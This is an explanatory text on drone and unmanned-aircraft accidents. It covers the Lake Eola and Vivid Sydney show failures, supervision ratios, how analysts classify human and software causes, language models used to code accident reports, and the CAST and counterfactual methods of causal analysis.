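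Such checks can create new hazards. A helicopter whose engine keeps running on the ground because of a wrong air-pressure reading could injure people approaching it, so each new rule needs its own tests. A coarse check avoids much of this trouble, since it only has to tell two feet from 500, which takes less accuracy than landing the aircraft.

The Fire Scout's designers have less of an excuse than the Global Hawk's, since altimeters are known to fail and the plans for the production aircraft already included duplicate electronics. Northrop Grumman flew the prototype without them. Leaving them out may have been a sensible saving for a test over a military range, where a crash was unlikely to hurt anyone. If so, the company accepted the risk and cannot claim the failure was unforeseeable.

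The phrase fits the MK30 only in part. Its motors probably cut out just as the software required for a drone on the ground, but the NTSB traced the wrong height measurement to the update, and nobody would have designed that error into the drone. For the YFQ-42A, it isn't yet clear whether the autopilot followed a bad requirement or failed to follow a good one. Liability law determines whether a manufacturer must pay for either kind of fault.

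### How a fleet comes to share a fault

Pilots make mistakes individually, but a software fault can bring down every aircraft in a fleet. If 100 pilots each have a one in 100 chance of crashing on a given day, independently of each other, the fleet will lose an average of one aircraft a day and will almost certainly not lose all 100 at once. If 100 aircraft instead receive a new software update every day, and each update has a one in 100 chance of containing a fault that brings them all down, the average loss is still one aircraft a day. But on average, the whole fleet is lost on one day in every 100, and there are no crashes on the other 99.

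Faults usually need a trigger, such as dust, a steep taxi route or an unusual load, so they rarely bring down a fleet all at once. An operating company can therefore try an update on a few aircraft first, but a small trial is likely to find only common faults. If a fault causes a crash in one landing out of 1,000, a trial of 100 landings has about a 10% chance of revealing it. A fleet that then makes 2,000 landings a day would have, on average, two crashes on the first day.

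The trigger at Pendleton seems to have been common, because two drones failed within four minutes. Amazon found the fault in testing, before it could bring drones down over customers' homes. But the second drone crashed in the same way before anyone had stopped the tests or used the evidence from the first.

Grounding the fleet after an unexplained loss protects only the aircraft that have not yet taken off. Those in the air still have to land, and calling them back early won't help if the fault is in the landing software. They need another way to come down safely, such as a command that keeps the motors running until a person confirms the touchdown. Williams explains that the Army's Shadow landed automatically, but the pilot stopped the engine by command after an observer outside reported that the aircraft was down. This arrangement would have prevented the shutdowns on the Fire Scout and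 the MK30s, provided that the observer could see the aircraft. It also needs a person at every landing, which a delivery company would find expensive, and that person could stop the wrong engine.

Spare equipment doesn't help much if all of it runs the same code. Two computers running the same program on the same wrong height will produce matching results, which may give the crew false confidence. Protecting against a shared fault requires something that works differently, such as a mechanical switch, another kind of height sensor or a separately written check.

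Aircraft can also share a fault without carrying identical software. The Global Hawk's 155-knot entry came from a planning program on the ground, which could have put the same speed into any aircraft's plan. At Tolleson, the two drones followed a route that the company had last checked before the crane went up. An investigator who looked only at the flight software would miss both of these shared sources of error.

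Shared software makes repairs easier. After the Nogales crash, the operating company had to change each pilot's habits, whereas General Atomics could correct the YFQ-42A's autopilot once and install the new version on every aircraft. But engineers who repair a landing system under pressure to resume flights can introduce a new fault, which the update would then spread to the whole fleet. The corrected version therefore needs as much testing as the one it replaces.

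## Drone shows in Orlando and Sydney: one person supervising hundreds of aircraft

In a drone show, hundreds of small aircraft follow a single plan, so one mistake in the plan can affect many of them within a minute. The crew loads a flight path into each drone before take-off, and nobody steers. The remote pilot watches the sky and a screen showing the state of the fleet. This form of supervisory control leaves the pilot little to do unless something goes wrong.

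On 21 December 2024 the American company Sky Elements flew a holiday show with 500 drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Drones collided soon after take-off, dozens fell, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. The NTSB published its final report on 15 September 2026. The news reports *NTSB* (WDBO, 2026) and *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (FOX 35, 2026) summarise it.

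### A fleet that was ready to fly the wrong plan

The crew set out the drones in a grid on a small peninsula in the lake. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones failed to accept their launch data, so the crew worked on the Wi-Fi until all 500 were on the network, about five minutes before showtime. They then restarted the whole fleet. Every drone showed green except two, which the crew removed, and the countdown began.

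A green light meant that a drone was ready to fly its plan, but did not confirm that the plan was in the right place. According to WDBO, investigators found four errors in the settings.

| Setting | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the show | About 5 metres from the intended point | The software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths |
| Heading | Rotated by about 7 degrees | The flight area moved towards the spectators |
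| Change to the centre | Only 498 of the 500 drones received it | Two drones had different positions |
| Boundary buffer | 5 metres instead of the company's new standard of 1 metre | A drone could stray farther before it reached the boundary |

The preliminary report also found that the crew had not sent the file containing the final flight paths. The news accounts of the final report don't mention this error. It did no harm if the two drones that missed the update were the two the crew removed, but the accounts don't establish whether they were.

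Together, the errors moved the show about 18 metres (59 feet) closer to the audience. Most of this must have come from the heading, because the centre was only 5 metres out. Rotating a plan by 7 degrees moves each point by about 12 centimetres for every metre between it and the pivot, so the error is largest at the edge of the show. A point 106 metres away would move 13 metres, and the misplaced centre could add the other 5 if it shifted the plan in the same direction.

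The wrong centre probably did more to cause the collisions. Suppose the drones stand a metre apart and the software matches each one to the nearest starting point in the plan. If the plan is offset by 5 metres, the software can give a drone the path meant for one five places away. WDBO reports that several drones crossed paths during take-off and collided. Spectators saw the layers of the grid rise unevenly.

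The buffer is the distance a drone may stray outside its planned area before it reaches the hard boundary, so a larger buffer puts that boundary closer to the audience. Sky Elements had cut the buffer from 5 metres to 1 only 12 days earlier, but the pilot had not updated the laptop, which still had the old setting. This boundary error reduced the audience's protection by 4 metres, compared with about 18 metres from the misalignment.

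### The injury and the decision to continue

The drone that hit the boy weighed about a kilogram and was in the air for less than a minute. According to FOX 35, it climbed to about 138 feet, hovered briefly and came down after an impact. It reached 66 miles an hour before it crossed the boundary, and its last recorded speed was about 45. It struck the boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery.

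Without air resistance, an object dropped from 138 feet would reach about 64 miles an hour at the ground. The drone went slightly faster than that while still inside the boundary, which suggests that its motors were driving it. At that speed it would have crossed the extra 4 metres of buffer in about a seventh of a second. Even if the boundary had been in the right place, a drone moving that fast would have travelled some distance after its motors stopped.

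The pilot had worked on about 300 shows over three years. After the collisions he watched the remaining drones, directly and on his screen, and let the show continue. He told investigators that pausing the show and recovering the drones involved several steps, and that letting them finish was safer because they were flying set paths. The rest of the fleet completed the show and landed without incident.

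His reasoning makes some sense. A pause would have left hundreds of drones hovering where they were, and each would have needed a clear route back. The drone that hit the boy was probably already down by the time he had considered this, so stopping the show might not have prevented the injury. But the remaining drones were following a plan that put them 18 metres too close to the audience, and their safe landing doesn't show that the risk was acceptable.

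Looking back on the time before take-off, the pilot told investigators that "running through my checklist one more time would have made the difference". He thought that would have taken another five or ten minutes.

FOX 35 reports that 43 drones went out of control, which may be too low. According to WDBO, 42 drones went to the NTSB's laboratory, the police recovered one, and investigators never found another five in the lake, for a total of 48. FOX 35's figure matches the number of drones recovered.

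### A second pilot

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to centre the show over where the drones actually stood. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check the critical settings. The lack of such a process explains more than the probable cause does, because the pilot was under time pressure and a single check of the software against the site could have caught several of the errors.

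Sky Elements accepted the findings and acknowledged that its crew had not followed its procedures that night. It told FOX 35 that it now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, independent verification of the settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. Locking the settings should prevent a laptop from keeping an old boundary. The company also told the NTSB that it would allow more time for setup, which addresses the pressure the pilot described.

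However, Sky Elements announced in a January press release, *Drone Light Show Alliance Launches First Industry Standards for Safe, Compliant Operations* (2026), that a new FAA waiver allowed the second certified pilot to check the settings remotely. A remote checker can compare a heading with the site plan, but the main error at Lake Eola was a mismatch between the software and the drones on the ground. To catch that, the checker needs evidence of where the drones are. The drones measure their own positions by satellite, so software could compare the middle of the grid with the centre of the show and block the launch if they were metres apart.

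A second pilot can also introduce a new way to fail. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigated a Phoenix Wings Orca that crashed in a Warwickshire wood in March 2025 while approaching a landing site beside a hospital. It had a remote pilot and a safety pilot, each with a controller. The two controllers were out of sync, and the safety pilot's was still set to "disarm" when the aircraft took off. Combined with a software bug, this shut the aircraft down in flight. The mismatch resembles the one between the consoles at Nogales. A second person who checks the settings but has no live controls avoids this risk.

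### Sydney, May 2026

At Vivid Sydney, an annual festival of light, 89 drones fell during a show over Cockle Bay on 25 May 2026. Nobody was hurt. The show used up to 1,000 drones and normally lasted about 12 minutes. SkyMagic, the British company that flew it, blamed an unforeseen change in radio frequency after take-off. *Diváci show v Sydney nevěřili svým očím*, a Czech report from iDNES.cz that draws on the BBC, describes this as a change in the surrounding radio environment.

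According to SkyMagic, the change made the drones' positions less accurate, and some of them began an automatic emergency landing. Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video* quotes the company as saying that the crew then held the fleet still in the air with a stop command, assessed the problem, and ordered the unaffected drones home. An onlooker quoted in Man of Many's *RIP to the 89 Vivid Drones That Plunged Into Sydney Harbour* also remembered the drones freezing for several minutes before trying to return.

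Landing is sensible when a drone's position is uncertain, because the drone may otherwise hit its neighbours. Over a harbour, however, landing straight down destroys the drone. If the company's account is right, the 89 drones fell because their software followed its emergency rule, whereas the drones at Lake Eola collided because they were following the wrong paths.

SkyMagic and the festival said that no drones had left the safety zone, as far as the festival knew. But a harbour worker quoted in Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay* thought the drones were well outside it and said one had come down within metres of people he was with. Another witness saw drones hit the marina wharf and nearly strike workers. Both sides could be right about where the drones landed if the zone included part of the wharf and workers were inside it, but that would mean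 the crew had not kept people out of the zone.

None of these accounts contains an official finding on the cause. Bored Panda reported that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau was gathering information, while iDNES.cz reported that it had opened an investigation. Three weeks later, in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), the academics Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts wrote only that the failure "has been blamed on radio interference". The head of the state tourism agency ruled out deliberate interference, while SkyMagic believed there had been no foul play but was still investigating. The radio explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company that flew the show.

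### How many aircraft one person can manage

The standard estimate, often called fan-out, starts from how long an aircraft can fly safely without attention:

number of aircraft = time alone ÷ (servicing time + waiting time) + 1

Servicing time is how long the person needs to deal with one aircraft. Waiting time is how long that aircraft waits because the person is busy or hasn't noticed it. Suppose each aircraft can be left for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. While the first flies alone, the person has time to service six others, so one person can manage seven in all. If each aircraft also waits 10 seconds, that number falls to four (60 ÷ 20 + 1).

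Waiting matters this much because it uses up time just as servicing does. A clearer alarm that helps the person notice a problem sooner can do as much as a faster fix to increase the number of aircraft one person can supervise.

The formula implies that, with 10 seconds of servicing per drone and no waiting, one person could manage 500 drones only if each could be left alone for 83 minutes. The Sydney show lasted 12 minutes, enough time for one person to give 72 drones 10 seconds of attention each. A 500-drone show works because almost none of the drones should need a person between take-off and landing, so the pilot does not service them individually.

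The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has accepted very high ratios of drones to pilots on this basis. Its rules normally limit a pilot to one small drone at a time, but it can waive that limit. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) allows Sky Elements to fly up to 18,825 drones with one remote pilot in command at a site near Blue Ridge, Texas, in September and October 2026. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver Number 107W-2026-01914* (2026) limits another drone show to 1,000 drones.

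Counting the rest of the crew makes the Texas ratio look less extreme. The waiver requires a second certified pilot, though the company's "Virtual Co-Pilot" process can replace that person for some systems. It also requires one observer for every 500 drones, or 38 for a full fleet. An observer could not follow 500 drones individually, but could notice a gap in a formation or a drone heading the wrong way.

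These ratios don't apply directly to deliveries. Show drones fly together for a few minutes above an area that the crew has cleared of people. Delivery drones fly separate routes over streets and gardens, and one may need attention because of a crane or a person at the drop point. If each intervention takes 30 seconds and no drone has to wait for attention, a supervisor can manage 20 delivery drones only if each can fly for at least nine and a half minutes between interventions.

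### When faults arrive together

The formula assumes that aircraft need attention at different times. But at Lake Eola, 43 drones went out of control at nearly the same moment. If each took 10 seconds, one person would need just over seven minutes to deal with them all. The last drone would wait seven minutes, and the average wait would be three and a half minutes.

The drone that hit the boy flew for less than a minute. Even if the pilot had started work the moment it took off, he could have dealt with only six drones in that time. If he had chosen them at random from the 43, he would have had about a one in seven chance of including this one. Dealing with all 43 within a minute would have taken eight people, each knowing at once which drones were theirs.

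Bad luck can't explain so many failures. If each of 500 drones has an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing during a show, there will be an average of one failure every two shows, and five or more drones will fail in only about one show in 5,800. A crew that sees five drones behaving strangely should therefore suspect a cause that could affect the whole fleet.

The Texas waiver contains rules of this kind. If five or more drones behave abnormally, the pilot must hold the show and land them. The pilot must land the show immediately if three drones hit the outer boundary, or if a collision does not trigger the normal emergency response. If these rules had applied at Lake Eola, the pilot would not have had to decide whether to continue.

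The waiver's rules fit Sydney less well. Drones that enter an emergency mode as intended don't count towards the limit of five, and the waiver gives landing after the loss of satellite positioning as an example. Eighty-nine such landings might therefore not trigger the rule. A separate rule covers the loss of the positioning signal, but it allows a minute for the signal to return, and many drones could fall in that time. Counting correct emergency landings as well would reveal a shared fault sooner. The limit would have to rise with the size of the fleet, though, because a few of 18,825 drones may well land early with low batteries in an ordinary show.

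Because no crew can respond to dozens of drones in seconds, the waiver relies on the drones to respond by themselves. A drone that crosses the inner boundary must return home or land, and one that crosses the outer boundary must switch off its motors. Beyond that lies an area without spectators, wide enough for a drone that loses power at the boundary to fall inside it. In its simplest form, without wind or air resistance, the distance is:

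distance = horizontal speed × √(2 × height ÷ g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A drone that loses power at a height of 50 metres while moving horizontally at 10 metres per second travels about 32 metres horizontally before it hits the ground. If it loses power at 196 metres at the same speed, it travels about 63 metres.

The larger figure is close to a real case. On 29 March 2025, a show in Durham, England, used 540 drones of the model flown at Lake Eola, with a clear area 60 metres wide around them. One climbed to 196 metres and left its permitted area, and its motors cut out automatically. The AAIB reports that it landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the clear area. Vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had led to wrong estimates of its position and height. The cut-out did stop the motors, but it relied on the drone's own faulty position estimate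 to detect that the drone had crossed the boundary.

### Sharing the aircraft among several people

NASA and university researchers are studying arrangements in which a few people manage many aircraft together, which they write as m:N, for m people and N aircraft. Suppose four supervisors have 12 aircraft each, and three of one supervisor's aircraft each need 10 seconds of attention at the same moment. The last of the three waits 20 seconds. If the supervisors share all 48 aircraft, three supervisors can take one each, and none of the aircraft waits.

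Sharing doesn't shorten the wait when a fault affects the whole fleet. If all 48 aircraft need attention at once, each supervisor has 12 to deal with and the last aircraft waits 110 seconds, with or without sharing. With sharing, a supervisor may also take on an aircraft they haven't been watching and, as with any transfer of control, must first find out what state it is in. If that takes another 10 seconds, most of the benefit in the first example disappears.

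In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied which tasks experienced drone pilots would want to hand over to automation. The team included two people from NASA's Langley Research Center. Ten participants watched recordings of simulated deliveries in a suburb of Waco, Texas, once with six drones and once with 12. For each of five stages, from planning to return, they rated their workload and trust and marked how much of the work they would want automated, from 0 (entirely manual) to 100 (entirely automatic).

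Average workload was 8.8 with six drones and 10.3 with 12, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This doesn't mean that 12 drones are as easy to manage as six. The participants only watched, so they never fell behind, and several comments suggest that six was already too many, with one participant calling four "the cutoff". The analysis also treated 100 ratings from ten people as independent. Comparing each person's ratings for six and 12 drones might have detected a difference.

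Participants wanted automation most for flying out and flying back, with an average of about 84 for each. The average for the delivery itself was 66, which was not reliably different from no preference. That stage included checking that the surroundings were safe, and some participants wanted a person to watch the video. Participants who trusted the automation more wanted it to do more of the work in the last three stages. Workload and self-confidence made no reliable difference.

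Zhang and colleagues present the study as work on m:N operations, but each participant judged the recordings alone, so the study can't show how well several people share a fleet. They also asked participants how they would respond when something went wrong, but left those answers out of the paper. A test of capacity would have to give a real team several faults at once and measure how long each aircraft waited for a response.

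### Is the pilot in control of any one aircraft?

To control a particular drone, a pilot has to notice what it is doing and send it a command in time. At Lake Eola, the drone that hit the boy came down from 138 feet at up to 66 miles an hour, so a pilot had a few seconds at most to respond. No pilot watching 500 drones could have picked it out and acted in that time. Stopping its motors might not have helped anyway, because the drone would have kept moving towards the crowd.

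The pilot could have stopped the whole show, but he said he chose not to because of the side effects. The command would have affected some 450 healthy drones as well as the 43 out of control. A careful pilot will be more reluctant to send a broader command, and is likely to send it later. According to the company, the Sydney crew immediately sent the command to stop their whole show, then sent a different command to the drones that were still working. Commands for part of a fleet, such as holding every drone near a collision, would give a pilot an option between doing nothing and stopping everything, though they would still be too slow for a drone that is already falling.

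Mejias and Roberts argue that autonomy shifts responsibility for handling an emergency from the pilot to the aircraft. The aircraft does act in the pilot's place, but it follows rules that people chose, and at Lake Eola people also entered the show's centre, heading and boundary. A pilot who can only stop the show as a whole has no effective control over a single drone once something has gone wrong with it.

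The pilot had far more control before take-off, when he could have moved the centre, corrected the heading or refused to launch, and had time to do so for all 500 drones. The FAA (2026) suspended a remote pilot's licence for multiple safety violations during the show. It is fair to hold a pilot to account for settings he could have checked, but the company was responsible for giving him enough time and a second person to check them.

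## How analysts sort the causes of a crash, and what changes when software decides

After the Lake Eola show, the NTSB named the pilot's failure to centre the show as the probable cause and also found that the company had no formal second check. Anyone compiling accident statistics has to reduce a finding like this to a table entry. An analyst could choose "human error" or "procedures", or blame the software for accepting a misplaced plan. Every published figure for the share of unmanned aircraft crashes that people cause depends on such choices.

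### Why the totals disagree

Williams gathered US military accident records up to early 2004 and counted how many accidents of each aircraft type involved human factors. He could count one accident in several categories, so the categories overlap.

| Aircraft | Accidents | With human factors | With a failure of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | 32 | 15 (47%) | 16 (50%) |
| Shadow | 24 | 5 (21%) | 10 (42%) |
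| Pioneer | 239 | 68 (28%) | 156 (65%) |
| Predator | 12 | 8 (67%) | 5 (42%) |

Pooling the four types gives a human share of 31%, but Williams did not pool them because their controls differ so much. The pooled figure would also mostly describe the Pioneer, which had more than three-quarters of the accidents. The records also cover accidents of different severity. The Air Force published summaries only of its Class A accidents, so the Predator's 67% excludes minor mishaps. The Predator figure is also based on so few cases that reclassifying one accident would change it by eight percentage points.

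The headings affect what the counts show. Williams kept maintenance errors apart from human factors because they did not involve the flight crew. He gave a separate heading to six Shadow accidents in which the automatic landing system failed. But he put the Global Hawk that taxied at 155 knots, a speed that planning software had entered, under human factors. A reader counting the crashes that involved software would have to look under several headings.

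A single set of accident records can produce very different figures for the share due to human error. Manning, Rash and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Human Causal Factors in U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents*, reviewed 56 Army accidents from fiscal 1995 to early 2003. Human error was the only recorded cause of six accidents (11%). Alone or with other causes, it contributed to 18 (32%). Leaving out the 17 accidents with no determined cause raises that second share to 18 of 39 (46%).

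The later *Review of U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accident Reports* (Feltman, Curry and Kelley, 2018) found human error in 69 of 288 accidents, or 24%, from fiscal 2011 to 2015. That count includes ten maintenance errors, which Williams would have put under another heading. Without them, the share is about 20%. Feltman, Curry and Kelley noted that Air Force studies had put the share at 50 to 60%, and attributed the difference to the Army's smaller and less mature aircraft, especially the Shadow, whose engine and control electronics often failed.

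The highest overall figure comes from a study that counted causal factors, whereas the Army reviews counted accidents. *An analysis of human causal factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) accidents* (Oncu and Yildiz, 2014) listed 287 causal factors in 68 accidents, about four per accident, and associated 65% of the factors with humans.

The share attributed to human error depends on what analysts count. Suppose five crashes each have only a mechanical cause, and another five each have one mechanical cause and three human ones. Human error contributed to five of the ten crashes (50%) and accounts for 15 of the 25 causes (60%), but it was not the sole cause of any crash.

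The amount of detail in the reports also affects which causes analysts find. Williams often had only a one-sentence account of an accident. In the 69 human-error cases that Feltman and colleagues studied, Army investigators had judged an individual's failure to be a definite factor in 34 and a suspected one in 30, and training to be a definite factor in only one but a suspected one in 27. Establishing that somebody skipped a step is easier than finding out why, so in a short report the blame will tend to fall on the last person who handled the aircraft. Feltman and colleagues could not test for most other influences on the crews because the reports usually included little about them beyond hours slept and worked.

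Crash totals omit many small-drone crashes. In the United States, the pilot of a small drone generally has to report a crash to the FAA only if it causes serious injury or more than $500 of damage to other people's property. SKYbrary's *Accident and Serious Incident Reports* (2024) quotes an NTSB definition under which a crash without death or serious injury counted as an accident only if the aircraft weighed at least 300 pounds and suffered substantial damage.

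Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) publishes more of the minor cases, but in varying depth. According to its *Investigating accidents to unmanned aircraft systems*, the AAIB sends a team to the site after a death, a life-threatening injury or a significant safety problem. It investigates some other cases by correspondence, starting with a form for the pilot. For the rest, it publishes only a short record based largely on what the aircraft's commander reported, and warns that it cannot guarantee that this information is accurate (AAIB, 2026). A study that mixes these three kinds of report will find more causes for the crashes that the AAIB examined more closely.

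### A rising human share without more human error

A percentage also depends on everything else that goes wrong. Suppose a fleet flies the same number of hours in each of three periods.

| Period | Human-caused crashes | Other crashes | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| After engineers improve the equipment | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| After crews also make fewer mistakes | 30 | 10 | 75% |

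Between the first and second periods, the human share of crashes rises from 40% to 67%, although people cause the same number of crashes. In the third period they cause a quarter fewer, and the share rises again. Feltman and colleagues expected this kind of change in the Army's fleet as engineers fixed the technical failures. To tell whether crews are getting worse, an analyst needs the number of human-caused crashes per flight hour or, better still, per landing, since many of them happen during landing.

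Automation can also lower the share of crashes attributed to human error without making anyone more careful. If software replaces a pilot who misjudges landings, those errors disappear from the "human" column. If the programmers then write a bad landing rule, an analyst may record the resulting crash as a failure of the aircraft. The programmers' mistake is also human error, but they made it months before the crash, and most classification schemes look mainly at crews and their commanders.

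### Coders disagree

Two analysts can read the same report and find different causes. Manning and colleagues called their coding somewhat subjective and accepted that other researchers might reach different conclusions. Oncu and Yildiz suggested that human error can affect the classification itself, because coders interpret an investigator's findings differently.

Analysts disagree partly about what counts as a cause. Williams cites an analysis by Tvaryanas in which 89% of Predator accident reports discussed the design of the controls and displays, but only 44% listed it as a causal factor. An analyst who counts every problem a report mentions will therefore blame design about twice as often as one who counts only the stated causes.

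The causes analysts find also depend on the scheme they use. Manning and colleagues sorted the same 18 human-error accidents by HFACS and by the Army's own system, which classes failures as individual, leader, training, support or standards. Under both schemes, an individual's act or failure was a factor in 61% of the accidents. But unsafe supervision was a factor in 50% under HFACS, while leader failure was a factor in 33% under the Army's system. Under HFACS, only one of the 18 accidents had a precondition, the tier where the MIT analysts placed the double-function lever at Nogales. Williams complained that this coding did not identify specific design faults, so he re-examined the Army's records himself.

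Researchers often report how frequently their coders agreed, but a plain percentage can be misleading. Suppose a cause is present in 10% of reports, and two coders each tick it for 10% of reports at random. They will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both left the box empty. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

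A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two coders agreed on 85% of reports and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa would be 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17, which is poor.

### Language models as coders

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could code far more reports than people have time to read. In a 2025 study, researchers gave seven models 200 drone reports from NASA's voluntary reporting system. Each model marked whether each of 18 HFACS categories applied to each report, producing 3,600 yes-or-no answers per model.

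The researchers scored each model by precision, the share of its ticks that were right, and recall, the share of the true factors that it found. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best model, GPT-4o-mini, had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.82, for an F1 of 0.76. The weakest had an F1 of 0.58, about the same as a program that answered "yes" every time without reading the reports. Because 1,522 of the 3,600 correct answers were "yes", such a program would have a precision of 0.42, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.59.

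On the ten categories closest to the pilot, human experts averaged 0.73, while the best of the three models compared with them averaged 0.67. Models were better than the experts at recognising bad decisions and deliberate rule-breaking, but worse at judging a pilot's state of mind. Another model, GPT-4o, missed 654 factors and wrongly added 304. Organisational factors made up 37.5% of the missed factors, perhaps because pilots describing a flight seldom mention how their company sets its budgets or writes its procedures.

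These scores may overstate how well the models performed. The researchers describe the reference answers in one place as the work of five experts coding independently, and in another as a model's output that experts then checked. If the second description is right, the experts may have accepted some answers that they would not have given themselves. Agreement between the experts exceeded 85%, but as the kappa example shows, that figure is a poor guide to agreement on the rarer categories.

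A model with high recall could still help pick out reports that deserve a closer look, with a person checking its answers. It can't supply facts missing from the report. If nobody recorded which software version a drone was running, the model's answer about whether an update caused the crash would be only a guess.

### The counterfactual test

Analysts use the counterfactual test to judge whether a crash would have happened without a given factor, which sorting by HFACS does not show. They imagine the same flight with only that factor changed and work out what would have followed. If the aircraft would have survived, the factor was necessary for the crash.

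A Belgian test flight in February 2016 had two such factors. According to SKYbrary, a wrongly made cable interrupted the control link to a 50-kilogram aircraft, and a separate flaw in the autopilot's design prevented normal recovery. The aircraft flew across Belgium into northern France and crash-landed when its engine stopped. The link would have held with a sound cable, and even after the link was lost, sound software would probably have brought the aircraft back. Both factors pass the test, so it makes little sense to call only one of them the "real" cause.

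The test has three weaknesses. When either of two faults would have been enough to cause the crash, removing only one would not have prevented it, so neither counts as a cause under the test. The test also counts conditions that nobody would call a fault, such as the takeoff, because the aircraft would not have crashed if it had stayed on the ground. Finally, the analyst has to choose what replaces the missing factor. "Without the pilot's command" could mean that the pilot did nothing or sent the right command, and the aircraft might survive only in the second case.

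### Leveson's systems approach

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which analysts use to look for failures of control instead of a chain of faults. It starts from safety constraints, conditions the system must never break, such as "the engine must not stop in the air".

People and software at several levels enforce these constraints, and Leveson calls each of them a controller. A controller sends commands, receives feedback and relies on a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. A pilot's process model is what the pilot believes about the aircraft, while an autopilot's is a set of stored values, such as the height and whether the wheels are on the ground. In STAMP, an accident happens when the controllers together fail to enforce a constraint, often because a process model no longer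 matches the facts. An accident can happen even if every part works as specified.

The method for applying STAMP to an accident is called CAST, for Causal Analysis based on System Theory. It has five main steps:

1. Define the loss, the hazard that led to it and the constraints that should have prevented it.
2. Draw the control structure, from the flight computer through the crew and the operating company to the manufacturer and the regulator, with the commands and feedback that pass between them.
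3. For each controller, establish what it did or failed to do, what feedback it had, and why a person's action seemed right at the time.
4. Look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or a gradual change in practice.
5. Recommend changes to the structure.

An experimental drone's test flight over Salisbury Plain in December 2025 led to the kind of repair that analysts look for with CAST. A fault in the navigation module took the drone outside its permitted area, and the flight was deliberately ended once the drone was over safe ground. The AAIB reports that the operating company then added backup navigation sources and a clear alert for the remote pilot. In Leveson's terms, the first change corrects the software's process model and the second corrects the pilot's.

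### Where the two methods differ

A simplified landing failure shows how the answers can differ. Suppose an aircraft's software is designed to stop the engine after landing, and registers a landing if either of two laser altimeters reads below one metre. In fog, both lasers read half a metre when the aircraft is still 100 metres up. A height warning appears, and the crew has 20 seconds to abort before the engine stops. They do nothing, because the instruction in their manual is to disregard that warning in fog. The manufacturer has already received a report of the same false reading but has not passed it on.

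| Factor | Would the aircraft have crashed without it? | What CAST would find |
|---|---|---|
| The first laser's false reading | Yes, because the second laser gave the same reading | Both lasers fail in fog, so the software needs a different kind of height measurement |
| No check against satellite height | No | Nothing in the software enforced the rule against stopping the engine in the air |
| The crew's failure to abort | No | The manual had given the crew a false picture of what the warning meant |
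| The manufacturer's silence about the earlier report | Uncertain, since the crew might have flown anyway | Crews had no reliable way to learn of known faults |
| The decision to fly that day | No | A problem only if somebody should have set a limit for fog |

The methods agree about the missing height check. They differ most clearly over the first laser, which the counterfactual test doesn't count as a cause even though its reading was dangerously wrong. An analyst can avoid this problem by removing both lasers' false readings together, but only after noticing that the lasers share a weakness. The test also counts the crew's inaction as a cause. An analyst using CAST accepts that the crew could have aborted, then asks why they didn't, which leads to the manual.

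CAST has drawbacks too. It can produce a long list of flaws without showing which mattered most, and after any crash an analyst can find some message that should have reached someone but didn't. It also needs information about managers and manufacturers that a short accident report won't contain. The two methods work better together, with analysts using CAST to identify possible causes and the counterfactual test to check how much correcting each one would have helped.

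CAST has an advantage over HFACS for automated aircraft. Under HFACS, analysts would normally classify the landing software as a precondition for somebody's unsafe act, but in this example the crew followed their manual, so there may be no unsafe act. With CAST, analysts can examine the software's decision directly by asking what readings the software had and what rule it applied.

### The evidence a machine's decision leaves

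Investigators can ask a pilot what they saw and why they acted, but they need records to reconstruct a decision made by software. They use each kind of record to answer a different question.

| Record | Question it answers | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | What height, speed and position did the software receive? | Whether the sensor or the calculation was wrong |
| Internal states | Had the software registered a landing, a fault or a change of mode? | Which rule it was applying |
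| Software version | Which program was running? | Whether engineers are testing the right one |
| Configuration | What routes, weights, limits and overrides had people entered? | Whether the wrong number came from the crew or the code |
| Link records | Which commands arrived, and when? | Whether the aircraft mishandled a command or never received it |

A Tekever AR3, a small fixed-wing aircraft, suddenly pitched down and banked during a training flight at Aberporth in Wales in March 2025. The AAIB reports that the aircraft's records included the commands from the ground station and the demands the aircraft sent to its servos, the motors that move the control surfaces, but not the positions the servos reached. The manufacturer concluded that a servo had most probably failed. A record of demands can show whether the software commanded the dive, but without the servo positions, investigators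 can't directly confirm that a servo failed to move as demanded.

At a British drone show in 2025, 17 drones started late, and 16 drones later collided and fell into the safety zone. The operating company had assessed the radio conditions as good, and its test flights had succeeded. According to the AAIB, logs from the 17 drones indicated that poor radio conditions had kept them from receiving the original start command. Without those logs, an analyst might have blamed the late start on the drones' software.

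A recorder can also miss a brief event if it stores data too infrequently. Watchkeeper's software could register a touchdown if its touch score stayed high for a tenth of a second. A recorder that stored the score once a second would have about a one in ten chance of catching a peak that short. The log could then look normal even though the software had responded to a real value. The FAA has sponsored research on what unmanned aircraft should record, including ASSURE's *A55 Identify Flight Recorder Requirements for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration* (2024).

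### Replaying the decision

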